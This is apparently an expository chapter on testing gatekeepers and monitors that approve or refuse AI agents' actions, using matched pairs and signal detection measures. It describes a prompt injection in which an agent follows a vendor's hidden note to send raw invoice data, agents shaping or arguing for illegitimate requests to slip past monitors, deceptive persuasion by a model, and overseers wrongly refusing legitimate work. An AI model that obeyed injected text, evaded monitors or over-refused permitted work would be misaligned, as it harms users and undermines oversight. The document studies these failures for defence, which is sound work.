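Yan's required and overreach actions also differ in more than whether the task called for them. For example, both actions that touched private data were overreach, so a participant could correctly refuse them by refusing anything private, without thinking about the task. A matched pair removes such shortcuts because its two requests are as alike as possible, apart from the detail that makes one legitimate and the other not.

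Matched pairs have been used to test language models before. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made small changes to test items to find where a model's answers change. *XSTest* (2023) applied the idea to refusals, with 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe counterparts. It pairs a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program) with one about how to kill a person, which catches a model that complies with everything. But that edit changes the action itself, so a gatekeeper can tell the two requests apart just by knowing that killing people is wrong. Jing and colleagues keep the action fixed, including the amount and the recipient, and change only the evidence of permission. For example, a $75 refund might be lawful while an employee has an active delegation to refund up to $100, but unlawful after a manager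 revokes it.

For the payroll file, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the standard, which here is that a file may leave only while a manager's approval is in force.
2. Write one scenario and fix every detail of the action. Sending a different file, or using a different recipient, makes it a different request.
3. Choose the one fact that decides legitimacy and change it. In the first version the approval stands, and in the second the manager withdrew it yesterday.
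4. Give the unchanged version a decoy of the same length. If only the illegitimate version contains the word "withdrawn", a gatekeeper can search for the word. The legitimate version could record the withdrawal of approval for some other file.
5. Use the same persuader for both versions, with equal length, urgency and detail. If the persuader is a model that argues live, give it the same instructions both times and don't tell it which version it is in.
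6. Hide the labels, shuffle the requests, and don't show both versions to the same person. A model can judge both, in separate conversations.

The gatekeeper must be able to see the fact that makes one request legitimate and the other illegitimate. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) proves that if the two versions look identical to the gatekeeper, it refuses each with the same probability, and so does no better on the pair than a coin toss. Such a pair makes every gatekeeper look useless, though it may still reveal a flaw in the system around the gatekeeper. Anthropic's classifier, for instance, does not see what the agent's tools return, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

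Step 3 allows only one change, and *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The paper audits a type of security score that estimates how far outside text, rather than the user, drove an agent's action. In its 24 cases, a user asks an agent to do something such as send money to Alice. In one version the user supplies the account number, and in a second the agent looks it up with a banking tool. Both transfers are legitimate and identical. In a third version the agent also uses the tool, but the money goes to Mallory. Moving the account number from the user to the tool pushed the score towards indicating an attack in all 24 cases, and on average it shifted the score further than switching the recipient to Mallory did. If the researchers had compared only the first and third versions, they would have changed both the source and the authorisation, and might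 have concluded that the score detected theft when it was mostly responding to the tool lookup.

In the same study, a defence called AttriGuard did poorly on matched requests. It checks whether an action would still happen if outside text had less influence. It blocked 36.3% of the unauthorised actions and 47.1% of the authorised ones, so its H − F was about −0.11, though the confidence interval included zero.

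Matched sets also allow a stricter score, in which the gatekeeper gets credit for a scenario only if it judges every version correctly. Jing and colleagues wrote four versions of each scenario, two lawful and two forbidden. When they asked the small model Qwen3.5-9B for a plain decision, it was right on 135 of 160 requests (84%), but fully right on only 22 of 40 scenarios. When they asked for a detailed structured answer, it let through no forbidden actions, but it approved only 10 of the 80 lawful requests and got no scenario fully right. This was mostly a formatting problem, because 125 of the 160 answers were unreadable and the system blocks the action when it can't read the answer. With software that forced the correct format, the model still let through nothing forbidden, approved 71 of the 80 lawful requests, and got 34 scenarios fully right. Testers should record unreadable answers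 separately, because the system blocks those requests without a judgment from the model.

### Easy items and accidental clues

A test with many legitimate requests can still measure very little if nobody would refuse them. Yan's required actions, for example, include searching the inbox for trip confirmations and looking up the travel time to the airport. If a gatekeeper wrongly refuses 20 of 50 difficult legitimate requests, F is 0.40. Adding 150 trivial requests that it always approves lowers F to 0.10 without improving the gatekeeper. Routine requests belong in a test meant to predict how often a gatekeeper will interrupt ordinary work, but their false-alarm rate should be calculated separately from that of the legitimate halves of matched pairs.

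Pairs can also be too easy. Two of the eight systems that Jing and colleagues tested made no mistakes on the 160 requests, so the test could not distinguish between them. These two systems, a larger Qwen model and GPT-OSS Safeguard, were also tested on 1,215 harder requests drawn from public access-control examples. Of the 767 lawful requests in that set, the Qwen model wrongly refused 10 and GPT-OSS Safeguard 174.

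Both the design of a test and the wording of its requests can give clues to which requests are legitimate. In Yan's study, 7 of the 10 prompts that people saw under automatic review were about overreach, compared with 7 of 18 when they saw every action. Yan had also told the first group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. Both facts made a prompt a hint to refuse, although that group approved slightly more overreach. A simple way to check the wording for clues is to show a separate model the agents' messages without any of the records. If it can still tell legitimate requests from illegitimate ones better than chance, the messages contain such clues.

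Testers who generate pairs in bulk need to check them in bulk. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) filters its candidate pairs with fixed rules, then has a language model judge their quality, and finally checks how models behave on them. Testers of gatekeepers should be careful with that last step, because removing the pairs on which a gatekeeper behaves unexpectedly could remove the ones it gets wrong.

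### Independent labellers and disputed items

The person who wrote a pair knows which fact decides it, so they can easily miss that the fact is unclear. Jing and colleagues had three people with security experience independently label all 200 of their language requests. The labellers saw the same policy, request and evidence as the models, and could mark a case as unclear. All three agreed on 186 requests. Their Fleiss' κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed the other 14 requests and overturned the majority's first answer in three.

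That is strong agreement, but the check had two weaknesses. The labellers saw all four versions of a scenario together, which made the changed fact easy to find. A gatekeeper sees one version at a time, so some requests may be less clear to it. All three labellers also came from security, and as Jing and colleagues acknowledge, people in medicine, law or finance might read some policies differently. Zhang and colleagues used a lighter check, in which two reviewers examined 35 of the 286 tasks and agreed on 94.3% of decisions about whether to keep or fix a task.

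Testers should decide how to treat items with disputed labels before testing any gatekeeper, since otherwise they can settle each dispute in favour of the result they hoped for. Deleting every disputed item makes the test easier than the gatekeeper's actual job. If labellers disagree because the standard is vague, the tester can rewrite it and have every item labelled again. If they agree on the standard but still disagree about the case, it is better to keep the item and report the results with and without it.

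Jing and colleagues did this for two requests in which one approval remained active after another was withdrawn, and the record did not restate who had issued the active one. The labellers called both requests lawful, but a strict reading left their status undecided. All eight systems had approved both, so leaving them out lowered each system's count of correct approvals by two and changed none of the conclusions. Two doubtful labels matter little among 160 test requests, but Yan's study had only seven overreach actions, and the airport call alone moved H by five to eight points.

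## Telling requests apart versus leaning towards refusal

Suppose that, on the same test, one gatekeeper refuses 84% of the illegitimate requests and 16% of the legitimate ones, while another refuses 98% and 50%. The second gatekeeper may be worse at telling the requests apart, or it may be just as good but readier to refuse. Balanced accuracy suggests that it is worse, with a score of 74% against the first gatekeeper's 84%. Signal detection theory suggests that the two are equally good. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, uses the same rates for two people trying to recognise faces, and concludes that they differ only in how readily they call a face familiar.

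The two faults need different remedies. A gatekeeper who can't tell requests apart needs better information or training, while one who leans too far towards refusal needs different instructions. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually because they have become less willing to call an item faulty rather than less able to spot the fault, so training them to spot faults would not solve the problem.

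### Impressions and a cut-off

Statisticians and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s, and its standard source is Green and Swets's *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Applied to gatekeepers, the theory assumes that each request gives the gatekeeper an impression of how wrong it is, and treats that impression as a single number. A request to send payroll data to an unknown address looks very wrong, while a request to read a calendar hardly looks wrong. Other people can't observe this number in a human gatekeeper, but a model may produce an explicit score.

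Requests of the same kind don't all seem equally wrong to the gatekeeper, because their details differ and its attention varies. Some legitimate requests look suspicious, and some illegitimate ones look fine. If a tester could plot how wrong each request seems, the plot would have two overlapping humps, with the illegitimate requests further towards "wrong". The gatekeeper sets a cut-off on this scale and refuses every request above it. H is the share of the illegitimate hump above the cut-off, and F is the share of the legitimate hump above it.

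Lowering the cut-off raises both H and F. A gatekeeper can increase H while reducing F only if the humps overlap less, which means the two kinds of request have to look more different.

### Calculating d′ and c

The simplest version of the theory assumes that both humps are normal distributions (bell curves) with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. The function z(p) gives the point below which a share p of a bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations above the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.98) is about 2. Spreadsheets calculate z with a function such as NORM.S.INV.

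Put the mean of the legitimate requests at 0 and call the cut-off k. A share F of these requests lies above k, so k = −z(F). The mean of the illegitimate requests lies some distance d′ further up. Measured from that mean, the cut-off is at k − d′, and a share H lies above it, so k − d′ = −z(H). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The two curves cross halfway between their means, at d′/2. The criterion c is the distance from that midpoint to the cut-off:

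c = k − d′/2 = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of 0 means that the gatekeeper can't tell the requests apart. A c of 0 means that it favours neither answer, a negative c that it leans towards refusal, and a positive c that it leans towards approval. The best value of c depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, so it isn't necessarily 0. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula for c, so readers need to check which sign convention other papers use.

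The table applies the formulas to the two gatekeepers above and to three sets of published rates from earlier in the text.

| Gatekeeper | H | F | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gatekeeper above | 0.84 | 0.16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Second gatekeeper above | 0.98 | 0.50 | 74% | 2.1 | −1.0 |
| People receiving AI advice | 0.80 | 0.66 | 57% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Claude Code classifier, first stage only | 0.934 | 0.085 | 92% | 2.9 | −0.1 |
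| Claude Code classifier, both stages | 0.83 | 0.004 | 91% | 3.6 | 0.8 |

The people receiving AI advice could barely tell right advice from wrong, and they also leaned towards rejecting all of it. Berger and colleagues reach the same two conclusions with their own signal detection model.

The two Claude Code rows show that the choice of score can reverse a ranking. The second stage made the classifier slightly worse by balanced accuracy, but better at telling actions apart by d′. It also moved the classifier from a neutral position to a clear lean towards approval. The gain in d′ is uncertain because there were only 52 illegitimate actions, but the two-stage design has a precedent in medicine, where radiologists learned to examine every X-ray with a low threshold for suspicion and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a higher threshold.

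### The ROC curve and its corners

A gatekeeper with a fixed d′ can produce many different pairs of H and F, depending on the cut-off. A graph of all these pairs, with F along the bottom and H up the side, is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. These are some of the points for a d′ of 2:

| Cut-off | F | H |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1 | 1 |
| c = −1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
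| c = 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| c = 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |

The more sensitive a gatekeeper is, the further its curve bows towards the top left, where H is 1 and F is 0. A gatekeeper with no sensitivity has a straight diagonal. Every curve runs from the corner where the gatekeeper approves everything to the corner where it refuses everything, so a gatekeeper observed only at one of these corners could have any curve.

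The formula for d′ also fails when both rates are 1 or both are 0, because z is infinite at those values and infinity minus infinity is undefined. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, most researchers assume a d′ of 0 in these cases. That score fairly describes what the gatekeeper did, but it isn't evidence that the gatekeeper can't tell requests apart.

The area under the ROC curve summarises sensitivity over all cut-offs. It runs from 0.5 for a gatekeeper who can't tell the requests apart to 1 for a perfect one. If a tester showed the gatekeeper one legitimate and one illegitimate request side by side, the area would be the share of pairs in which the gatekeeper picked out the illegitimate one. Under the assumptions above, the area is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position back into a share. A d′ of 2 gives an area of 0.92.

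Testers could show the gatekeeper a legitimate and an illegitimate request side by side and ask it to pick the legitimate one. Any lean towards refusal would then have no effect. With matched pairs, though, this test would be much easier, since the gatekeeper could compare the two requests and find the one fact that differs. It would also differ from the gatekeeper's real work, where requests arrive one at a time.

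A better way to obtain the curve is to have gatekeepers rate each request from 1 (certainly legitimate) to 6 (certainly illegitimate). The tester can then place the cut-off between 1 and 2, then between 2 and 3, and so on, which gives five points on the curve from one session. A model that outputs a score allows many more. Wixted thinks the area under the curve is often more robust than d′ for applied work because it doesn't require equal bell curves.

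### Correcting rates of 0 and 1

More often only one rate is extreme. A gatekeeper might refuse all 20 illegitimate requests and 8 of the 80 legitimate ones, so H is 1 and d′ is infinite. That value isn't credible, because the gatekeeper would probably approve an illegitimate request in a longer test.

The log-linear correction deals with this by adding 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and adding 1 to the number of requests of each kind:

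H = (hits + 0.5) / (illegitimate requests + 1)

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (legitimate requests + 1)

Here H becomes 20.5/21, or 0.976, and F becomes 8.5/81, or 0.105, which gives a d′ of 3.2 and a c of −0.4. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations to compare this log-linear correction with a rule that adjusts only extreme rates. That rule replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of requests the rate is based on. It is more common, but Stanislaw and Todorov think it may be less satisfactory. Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every gatekeeper, even when no rate is extreme. Chen and colleagues used it for their language-model overseers, which caught nearly every planted error.

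With the correction, d′ depends partly on the size of the test. A gatekeeper that makes no mistakes gets a corrected d′ of 2.9 on six legitimate and six illegitimate requests, and 5.2 on a hundred of each, so near-perfect scores from tests of different sizes aren't comparable.

The correction can also mislead when the numbers of legitimate and illegitimate requests are unequal. With 20 illegitimate and 80 legitimate requests, a gatekeeper that refuses everything gets an H of 20.5/21 and an F of 80.5/81. Its d′ is then about −0.5, which wrongly suggests that it is slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests than illegitimate ones. The conventional value of 0 is better in that case. If many gatekeepers have extreme rates, the test is probably too short or too easy, and Wixted would rather fix the procedure than rely on a formula.

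### The approval-interface study

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the design of an approval screen helps people make these decisions. In its leading example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Following instructions hidden in a vendor's note, the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may use the tool, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is illegitimate only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

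Each participant used one of four screens:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The action-grounded prompt added the exact details of the call, such as the file and the recipient.
- The chronological log added the user's original instructions and a full list of earlier events in time order.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It didn't tell the participant whether this broke the user's rule.

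The participants were 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 for each screen. After two practice trials, each judged six benign and six malicious requests in a session of about 20 minutes, which gave 960 decisions. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement.

Hossain and colleagues mainly measured the share of malicious requests that participants approved. They also measured the share of benign requests approved, because a screen could reduce unsafe approvals merely by making people reject everything.

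| | Conventional | Action-grounded | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests approved, of 120 | 66 | 52 | 39 | 29 |
| Benign requests approved, of 120 | 110 | 108 | 105 | 103 |
| Questions about the action answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding facts. Hossain and colleagues care most about comparing the log with the ledger, because only the arrangement of the facts differs. After adjusting for features of the requests and differences between participants, they estimate that people with the ledger approved malicious requests 7.9 percentage points less often than people with the log. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true difference with 95% probability under their model, runs from 19.7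 points less often to 3.8 points more often. People with the ledger also approved benign requests 1.7 points less often, with an interval from 10.9 points less often to 7.5 points more often. Hossain and colleagues therefore don't claim that the ledger keeps the approval rate for benign requests within five points of the log's.

The ledger looks promising, but the study can't establish that it beats a log. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analyses and describe them as exploratory. They don't say whether they assigned people to screens at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Volunteers who know they're in a study and see a malicious request half the time may also be more alert than someone at work who sees one a month.

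### Sensitivity and lean on the four screens

Hossain and colleagues don't report d′ or c. The values below are new calculations from their pooled counts.

| Screen | H | F | d′ | c | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.450 | 0.083 | 1.26 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Action-grounded | 0.567 | 0.100 | 1.45 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Log | 0.675 | 0.125 | 1.60 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Ledger | 0.758 | 0.142 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.90 |

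With the fuller screens, reviewers told the requests apart better and leaned less towards approval. The benign requests were needed to separate these effects, because either one alone would raise H. All four groups still leaned towards approval, though only slightly with the ledger.

The change in lean is better established than the gain in sensitivity. In a rough calculation that treats every decision as independent, d′ rises by 0.52 from the conventional prompt to the ledger (95% interval −0.02 to 1.06) and c falls by 0.57 (0.30 to 0.84). Both intervals are probably too narrow, since each person made 12 of the decisions. From the log to the ledger, d′ rises by 0.17 and c falls by 0.16, and zero is well inside both intervals.

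The value of c can also fall without reviewers becoming more willing to refuse, because c measures the cut-off from the midpoint between the two kinds of request. It falls if reviewers lower the cut-off, but also if illegitimate requests start to look worse, which raises the midpoint. With the legitimate requests fixed at 0, the cut-off fell from 1.38 to 1.07 between the conventional prompt and the ledger, and the midpoint rose from 0.63 to 0.89. Slightly more than half of the change in c therefore came from a greater willingness to refuse, which is reflected in the higher F.

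### What pooling hides

These figures treat the 20 people who used each screen as one reviewer, which can make people look less perceptive than they are. Suppose one reviewer has an H of 0.98 and an F of 0.50, and another has an H of 0.50 and an F of 0.02. Both have a d′ of about 2.1, but they lean in opposite directions. Pooled, they have an H of 0.74 and an F of 0.26, and their d′ drops to 1.3. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore recommend pooling only people with similar leans and similar sensitivity.

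Real groups can fail this condition. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* reports that experts comparing fingerprints said "different" more often than "same", while novices did the opposite. If the volunteers who used the conventional prompt differed more in how strongly they leaned towards refusal than those who used the ledger, part of the apparent gain in d′ would come from those differences rather than from the screen.

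Calculating d′ for each person and averaging would avoid the problem, but six requests of each kind are too few to do it well. Each rate can take only seven values. If everyone in a group had the same underlying F, 40% to 59% of people, depending on the screen, would wrongly refuse none of their six benign requests. Their scores would depend heavily on the correction.

*Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues instead for multilevel models, which estimate the group and the individuals in it together. Hossain and colleagues used such a model to calculate their intervals, and it allowed for differences between participants and between scenarios.

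Pooling requests also hides differences between types of request. The ledger group approved 22 of 80 malicious requests whose wrongness depended on earlier steps, compared with 29 of 80 for the log group. But when the violation ran through a chain of several steps, each group approved 7 of 30. A single d′ averages over requests where the ledger may help and requests where it apparently doesn't. Hossain and colleagues don't break down the benign approvals in the same way, so d′ can't be calculated for each type.

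### Do impressions really form two equal bell curves?

The calculations assume that wrongness comes in degrees, which may not be true of some requests. For example, a gatekeeper who reads an approvals log either notices the line that withdraws a manager's approval or misses it. If the gatekeeper notices it 60% of the time, and refuses 10% of requests on a hunch when nothing stands out, H is 0.64, F is 0.10 and d′ is 1.6. If the same gatekeeper becomes nervous and refuses 50% of requests when nothing stands out, H rises to 0.80 and F to 0.50, and d′ falls to 0.8. The gatekeeper still notices the line just as often, so d′ falls only because the model wrongly assumes degrees of wrongness.

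For this gatekeeper the better measure is (H − F)/(1 − F), which gives 0.6 in both cases. Wixted thinks all-or-nothing models are usually wrong, at least for memory, because people can report many degrees of confidence. Judging matched pairs that depend on one written fact is probably closer to all-or-nothing than remembering faces is. Ratings can help settle this, because an all-or-nothing gatekeeper would have a straight ROC line rather than a curved one.

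Even if impressions come in degrees, illegitimate requests could well vary more than legitimate ones, as they range from blatant theft to an unrequested phone call. Suppose legitimate requests have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while illegitimate requests have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. A gatekeeper whose cut-off is at 0 then has an H of 0.84 and an F of 0.50, so d′ is 1.0. With the cut-off at 2, H is 0.50 and F is 0.02, so d′ is 2.0. The measured sensitivity doubles although only the cut-off has changed.

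The tester can detect this problem from ratings but not from yes-or-no answers, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out. If the tester plots z(H) against z(F) for each cut-off, the points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the legitimate requests divided by that of the illegitimate ones. A slope of 1 means the two standard deviations are equal. Even if they aren't, the tester can calculate the area under the curve as Φ(intercept/√(1 + slope²)).

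In the approval-interface study, the four screens lie close to a line with a slope of about 2.7. The screens could therefore have changed only the cut-off, but this would require impressions of the benign requests to vary 2.7 times as much as impressions of the malicious ones, which seems unlikely. People using the fuller screens also answered more questions about the action correctly, which a change in how readily they refused wouldn't explain. Hossain and colleagues asked participants how confident they were, and such ratings might allow a proper test.

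### Does the cut-off stay put?

A single value of c describes a gatekeeper well only if the cut-off is stable. Benk and Miller (2026) found in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* that the cut-off can move within about half an hour. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, first in ten training trials with feedback and then in ten test trials without it. Some had no help, some saw an AI system's recommendation, with or without extra material, and some could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

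The conditions did not differ significantly in d′. But participants who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, and their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the group without help. In two of the three recommendation conditions, c was also lower at test than in training. It did not fall in this way for participants who had no AI help or who only explored the evidence. Since "present" was the positive answer and the task was a word puzzle, the direction of the change is weak evidence about gatekeepers. Two findings do carry over to them. A feature of the interface can shift c even when overall accuracy does not differ significantly between groups, and c can drift during a session.

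If one reviewer's cut-off shifts over time, this also lowers the measured d′, just as pooling results from reviewers with different leans does. Testers can check for drift by calculating c separately for the early and late parts of a session, if each part has enough requests of both kinds in random order.

### Requesters who choose their requests

Signal detection theory grew out of experiments in which the experimenter chose the tones or faces, which couldn't disguise themselves. An AI system making illegitimate requests can choose ones that look harmless. The distribution for illegitimate requests then moves towards the one for legitimate requests, and d′ falls even though the gatekeeper hasn't changed.

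Hossain and colleagues measured something like this in the software monitor behind their ledger, which records what the agent does and traces where each file came from. The monitor raised an alert in 69 of 80 ordinary attacks that depended on earlier steps, and in 60 of 80 when the attackers adapted their strategy to the monitor. It raised 5 false alerts in 120 benign cases both times. By the same formulas, d′ fell from 2.8 to 2.4.

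The criterion c rose from 0.3 to 0.5 because the attacks had become harder to recognise, which lowered the midpoint from which c is measured. F stayed the same, so the monitor's cut-off can't have moved relative to the benign requests. A tester who looked only at c might mistake the rise for leniency, tighten the monitor's rules and block more legitimate work. Hossain and colleagues fixed the adapted strategy in advance, so an attacker who could adjust during the test might do better still.

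The measure d′ has always depended on the signal as well as the observer. A listener's d′ is lower for a faint tone than for a loud one, and nobody thinks this discredits the measure. Similarly, d′ seems to describe one gatekeeper against one requester rather than a fixed property of the gatekeeper, so a published d′ should come with a description of who or what made the requests. If a gatekeeper will face several kinds of requester, its lowest d′ is more informative than the average, because an adversary with a choice of methods will pick the one that works best.

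## What persuasion changes in a gatekeeper's decisions

An AI system that chooses its requests can usually also argue for them. Its arguments can change a gatekeeper's decisions in at least three ways. They can make legitimate and illegitimate requests harder for the gatekeeper to tell apart, which lowers d′. They can make the gatekeeper more lenient, so that it releases more requests of both kinds and c rises. They can also backfire and make the gatekeeper suspicious, so that it refuses more requests of both kinds and c falls.

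These invented figures describe a gatekeeper who judges plain requests, and then similar requests with persuasive arguments attached:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Persuasion confuses the gatekeeper | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Persuasion makes it lenient | 0.69 | 0.07 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Persuasion makes it suspicious | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

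A test with only illegitimate requests measures only H. It can't distinguish confusion from leniency, because H falls from 0.84 to 0.69 in both cases, even though the confused gatekeeper refuses about twice as many legitimate requests as before and the lenient one refuses fewer than half as many. It also makes suspicion look like an improvement, because H rises to 0.93. A test with only legitimate requests can't distinguish confusion from suspicion, because F is 0.31 under both.

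Stricter instructions could return the lenient gatekeeper to its old cut-off. They would also raise the confused gatekeeper's H, but only by making it refuse even more legitimate requests.

The three effects can occur together, and persuasion can also help the gatekeeper. For example, an agent that persuades by pointing to the right line of a log may well raise the gatekeeper's d′.

### Explanations that make judges lenient

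In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that read both images and text. Given an image and a question about it, each model had to decide whether a proposed answer was correct. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The answers stayed the same while the accompanying text varied. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a wrongful release, and rejecting a right one corresponds to a wrongful refusal.

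| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Right answers rejected (F) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

On average, persuasion made the judges more lenient. With refusal as the positive response, the criterion c rose by 0.39 to 0.45. Mean sensitivity, d′, rose by less than 0.1, and the confidence intervals included zero. If Cai and colleagues had used only wrong answers, they would have seen the hit rate H fall by about 13 points and could easily have concluded that the judges had become worse at spotting errors.

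The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats, but worked no better than a plain justification. Text that looked like an explanation but had no substance moved the judges slightly towards rejection. An explanation taken from a different question made all 14 judges more suspicious and raised F by 30.7 points. The judges apparently responded to whether the text supported the answer, and hardly at all to how forcefully it did so.

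### Citations that also confuse

The clearest evidence of confusion comes from the question-answering experiment by Basta and colleagues. Seven language models answered questions, and a simulated user then pressed each model to change its answer. The user was right in some conversations and wrong in others. Compared with plain disagreement, citing a textbook made five of the seven models more inclined to change their answers. In four models, d′ also fell, even though the citations contained a clue that should have raised it. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

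More forceful wording added little. Two of the models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro, made fewer concessions when the statements were stronger, which may be a mild form of suspicion.

As a defence, Basta and colleagues told three of the models to treat insistence and claims of status as reasons to re-check an answer, and to change it only if an argument or fact survived the check. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B gave way to wrong users who claimed authority in 11% of conversations, down from 97%. But it also gave way less often to right users, in 38% of conversations, down from 99%. If resisting the user counts as refusal, H rose from 0.03 to 0.89 and F from 0.01 to 0.62. A test with only wrong users could not have measured F, so the instruction would have looked more successful than it was. GPT-6 Luna also gave way less often to both kinds of user, with no gain in d′.

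### Detailed accounts that make overseers suspicious

In the study by Chen and colleagues, more elaborate accounts of an assistant's work made some language-model overseers refuse more. The five overseers judged 19 tasks like the restaurant request described earlier. The assistant's recommendation either met all of the user's conditions or broke exactly one, and it came with one of four accounts of how the assistant had reached it:

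- no account
- a four-step summary
- a detailed walk through every condition, with assurances that the assistant had checked each one
- the same detailed account with an extra claim to have re-examined one condition, which was false whenever the recommendation was wrong

The overseers also saw customer reviews, with or without labels naming the restaurant each review described. Chen and colleagues ran every combination three times and analysed 4,551 readable judgments.

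The overseers caught 99.3% of the errors with no account and 100% with the most elaborate one. In 98.1% of these refusals, they named the condition that the recommendation had actually broken. But wrongful refusals became much more common in three of the overseers:

| Overseer | F without labels, from no account to the most elaborate | F with labels, from no account to the most elaborate |
|---|---|---|
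| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% to 96% | 25% to 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% to 75% | 26% to 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% to 58% | 5% to 30% |
| Two Claude Opus models | 22% to 30%, and 26% to 37% | No clear change |

Labelling the reviews cut the odds of a wrongful refusal to about a third. In about 60% of the wrongful refusals without labels, the overseer complained that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described, and labelling eliminated this complaint. But for the three models from other developers, F still rose as the account became more detailed. In about half of the remaining wrongful refusals, no review confirmed that the restaurant met a certain condition, and the overseer treated the restaurant as having failed it. A more detailed account makes more claims, so such an overseer can find more of them unproven.

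Length alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. Without labels, Qwen wrongly refused 98% of sound recommendations with the detailed account and 96% with the longer one that added a claim. Qwen's stated confidence didn't help identify its wrong refusals, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly refused and 94.9 when it correctly approved, but Gemma's confidence was nearly 16 points lower when it was wrong.

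The two Claude Opus models' decisions barely changed, and the small rises without labels could be chance. The models still refused more than a fifth of sound recommendations when there was no account, so a gatekeeper can be stable without being accurate. Both models come from the same developer, and a panel of five models is too small to establish whether size, training or something else kept their decisions stable.

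### Was it only suspicion?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts moved the overseers' cut-off but left their ability to spot errors intact. The paper's pooled figures for unlabelled reviews support this: d′ rose from 2.4 to 2.7, and c fell from −0.9 to −1.6. The same formulas give mixed results for individual models. Gemma's d′ rose from about 1.9 to 2.2, but Qwen's fell from about 2.2 to 0.7.

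Qwen's fall in d′ is hard to interpret. Its published values of c imply that it caught every error under both conditions, so H had no room to rise as F approached 1. By then Qwen was refusing almost every request, and its d′ depends largely on the correction for extreme rates. The overseers' stated reasons fit suspicion better than confusion, but these items can't rule out confusion.

The overseers in this study could always see a review that exposed the broken condition. The study therefore shows that a confident account doesn't make them ignore evidence in front of them, but not whether such an account can hide a flaw they have to look for. An agent that wants to send a payroll file after a manager has withdrawn approval, for example, would probably avoid showing the gatekeeper the withdrawal. Tests with subtler errors would help to show whether persuasion works in such cases.

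The visibility of the evidence may also explain why Cai and colleagues found leniency where Chen and colleagues found suspicion. Cai's judges had to find the evidence in an image, and they rejected only 42.4% of wrong answers even without an explanation. A judge that can't easily check an answer may rely on the explanation instead. In a separate set of easy questions, most of which the judges could answer correctly themselves, persuasive arguments still lowered H, but by less, from 84% to 77%. The difficulty of checking therefore can't be the only reason for the leniency. Chen and colleagues also told their overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong, and the two studies used different models.

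### Truthful and deceptive persuasion of people

People respond to persuasion too. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested them with truthful and deceptive arguments in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (often cited under Philipp Schoenegger, another lead author). Participants earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz with two choices per question. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a person who earned a bonus for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

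Claude was more persuasive than human persuaders in both arms. When it argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose that answer 88.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% for humans. When it argued for the wrong answer, they chose that answer 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for humans. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had a significant advantage over human persuaders only in the deceptive arm, though the human figures came from the original experiment.

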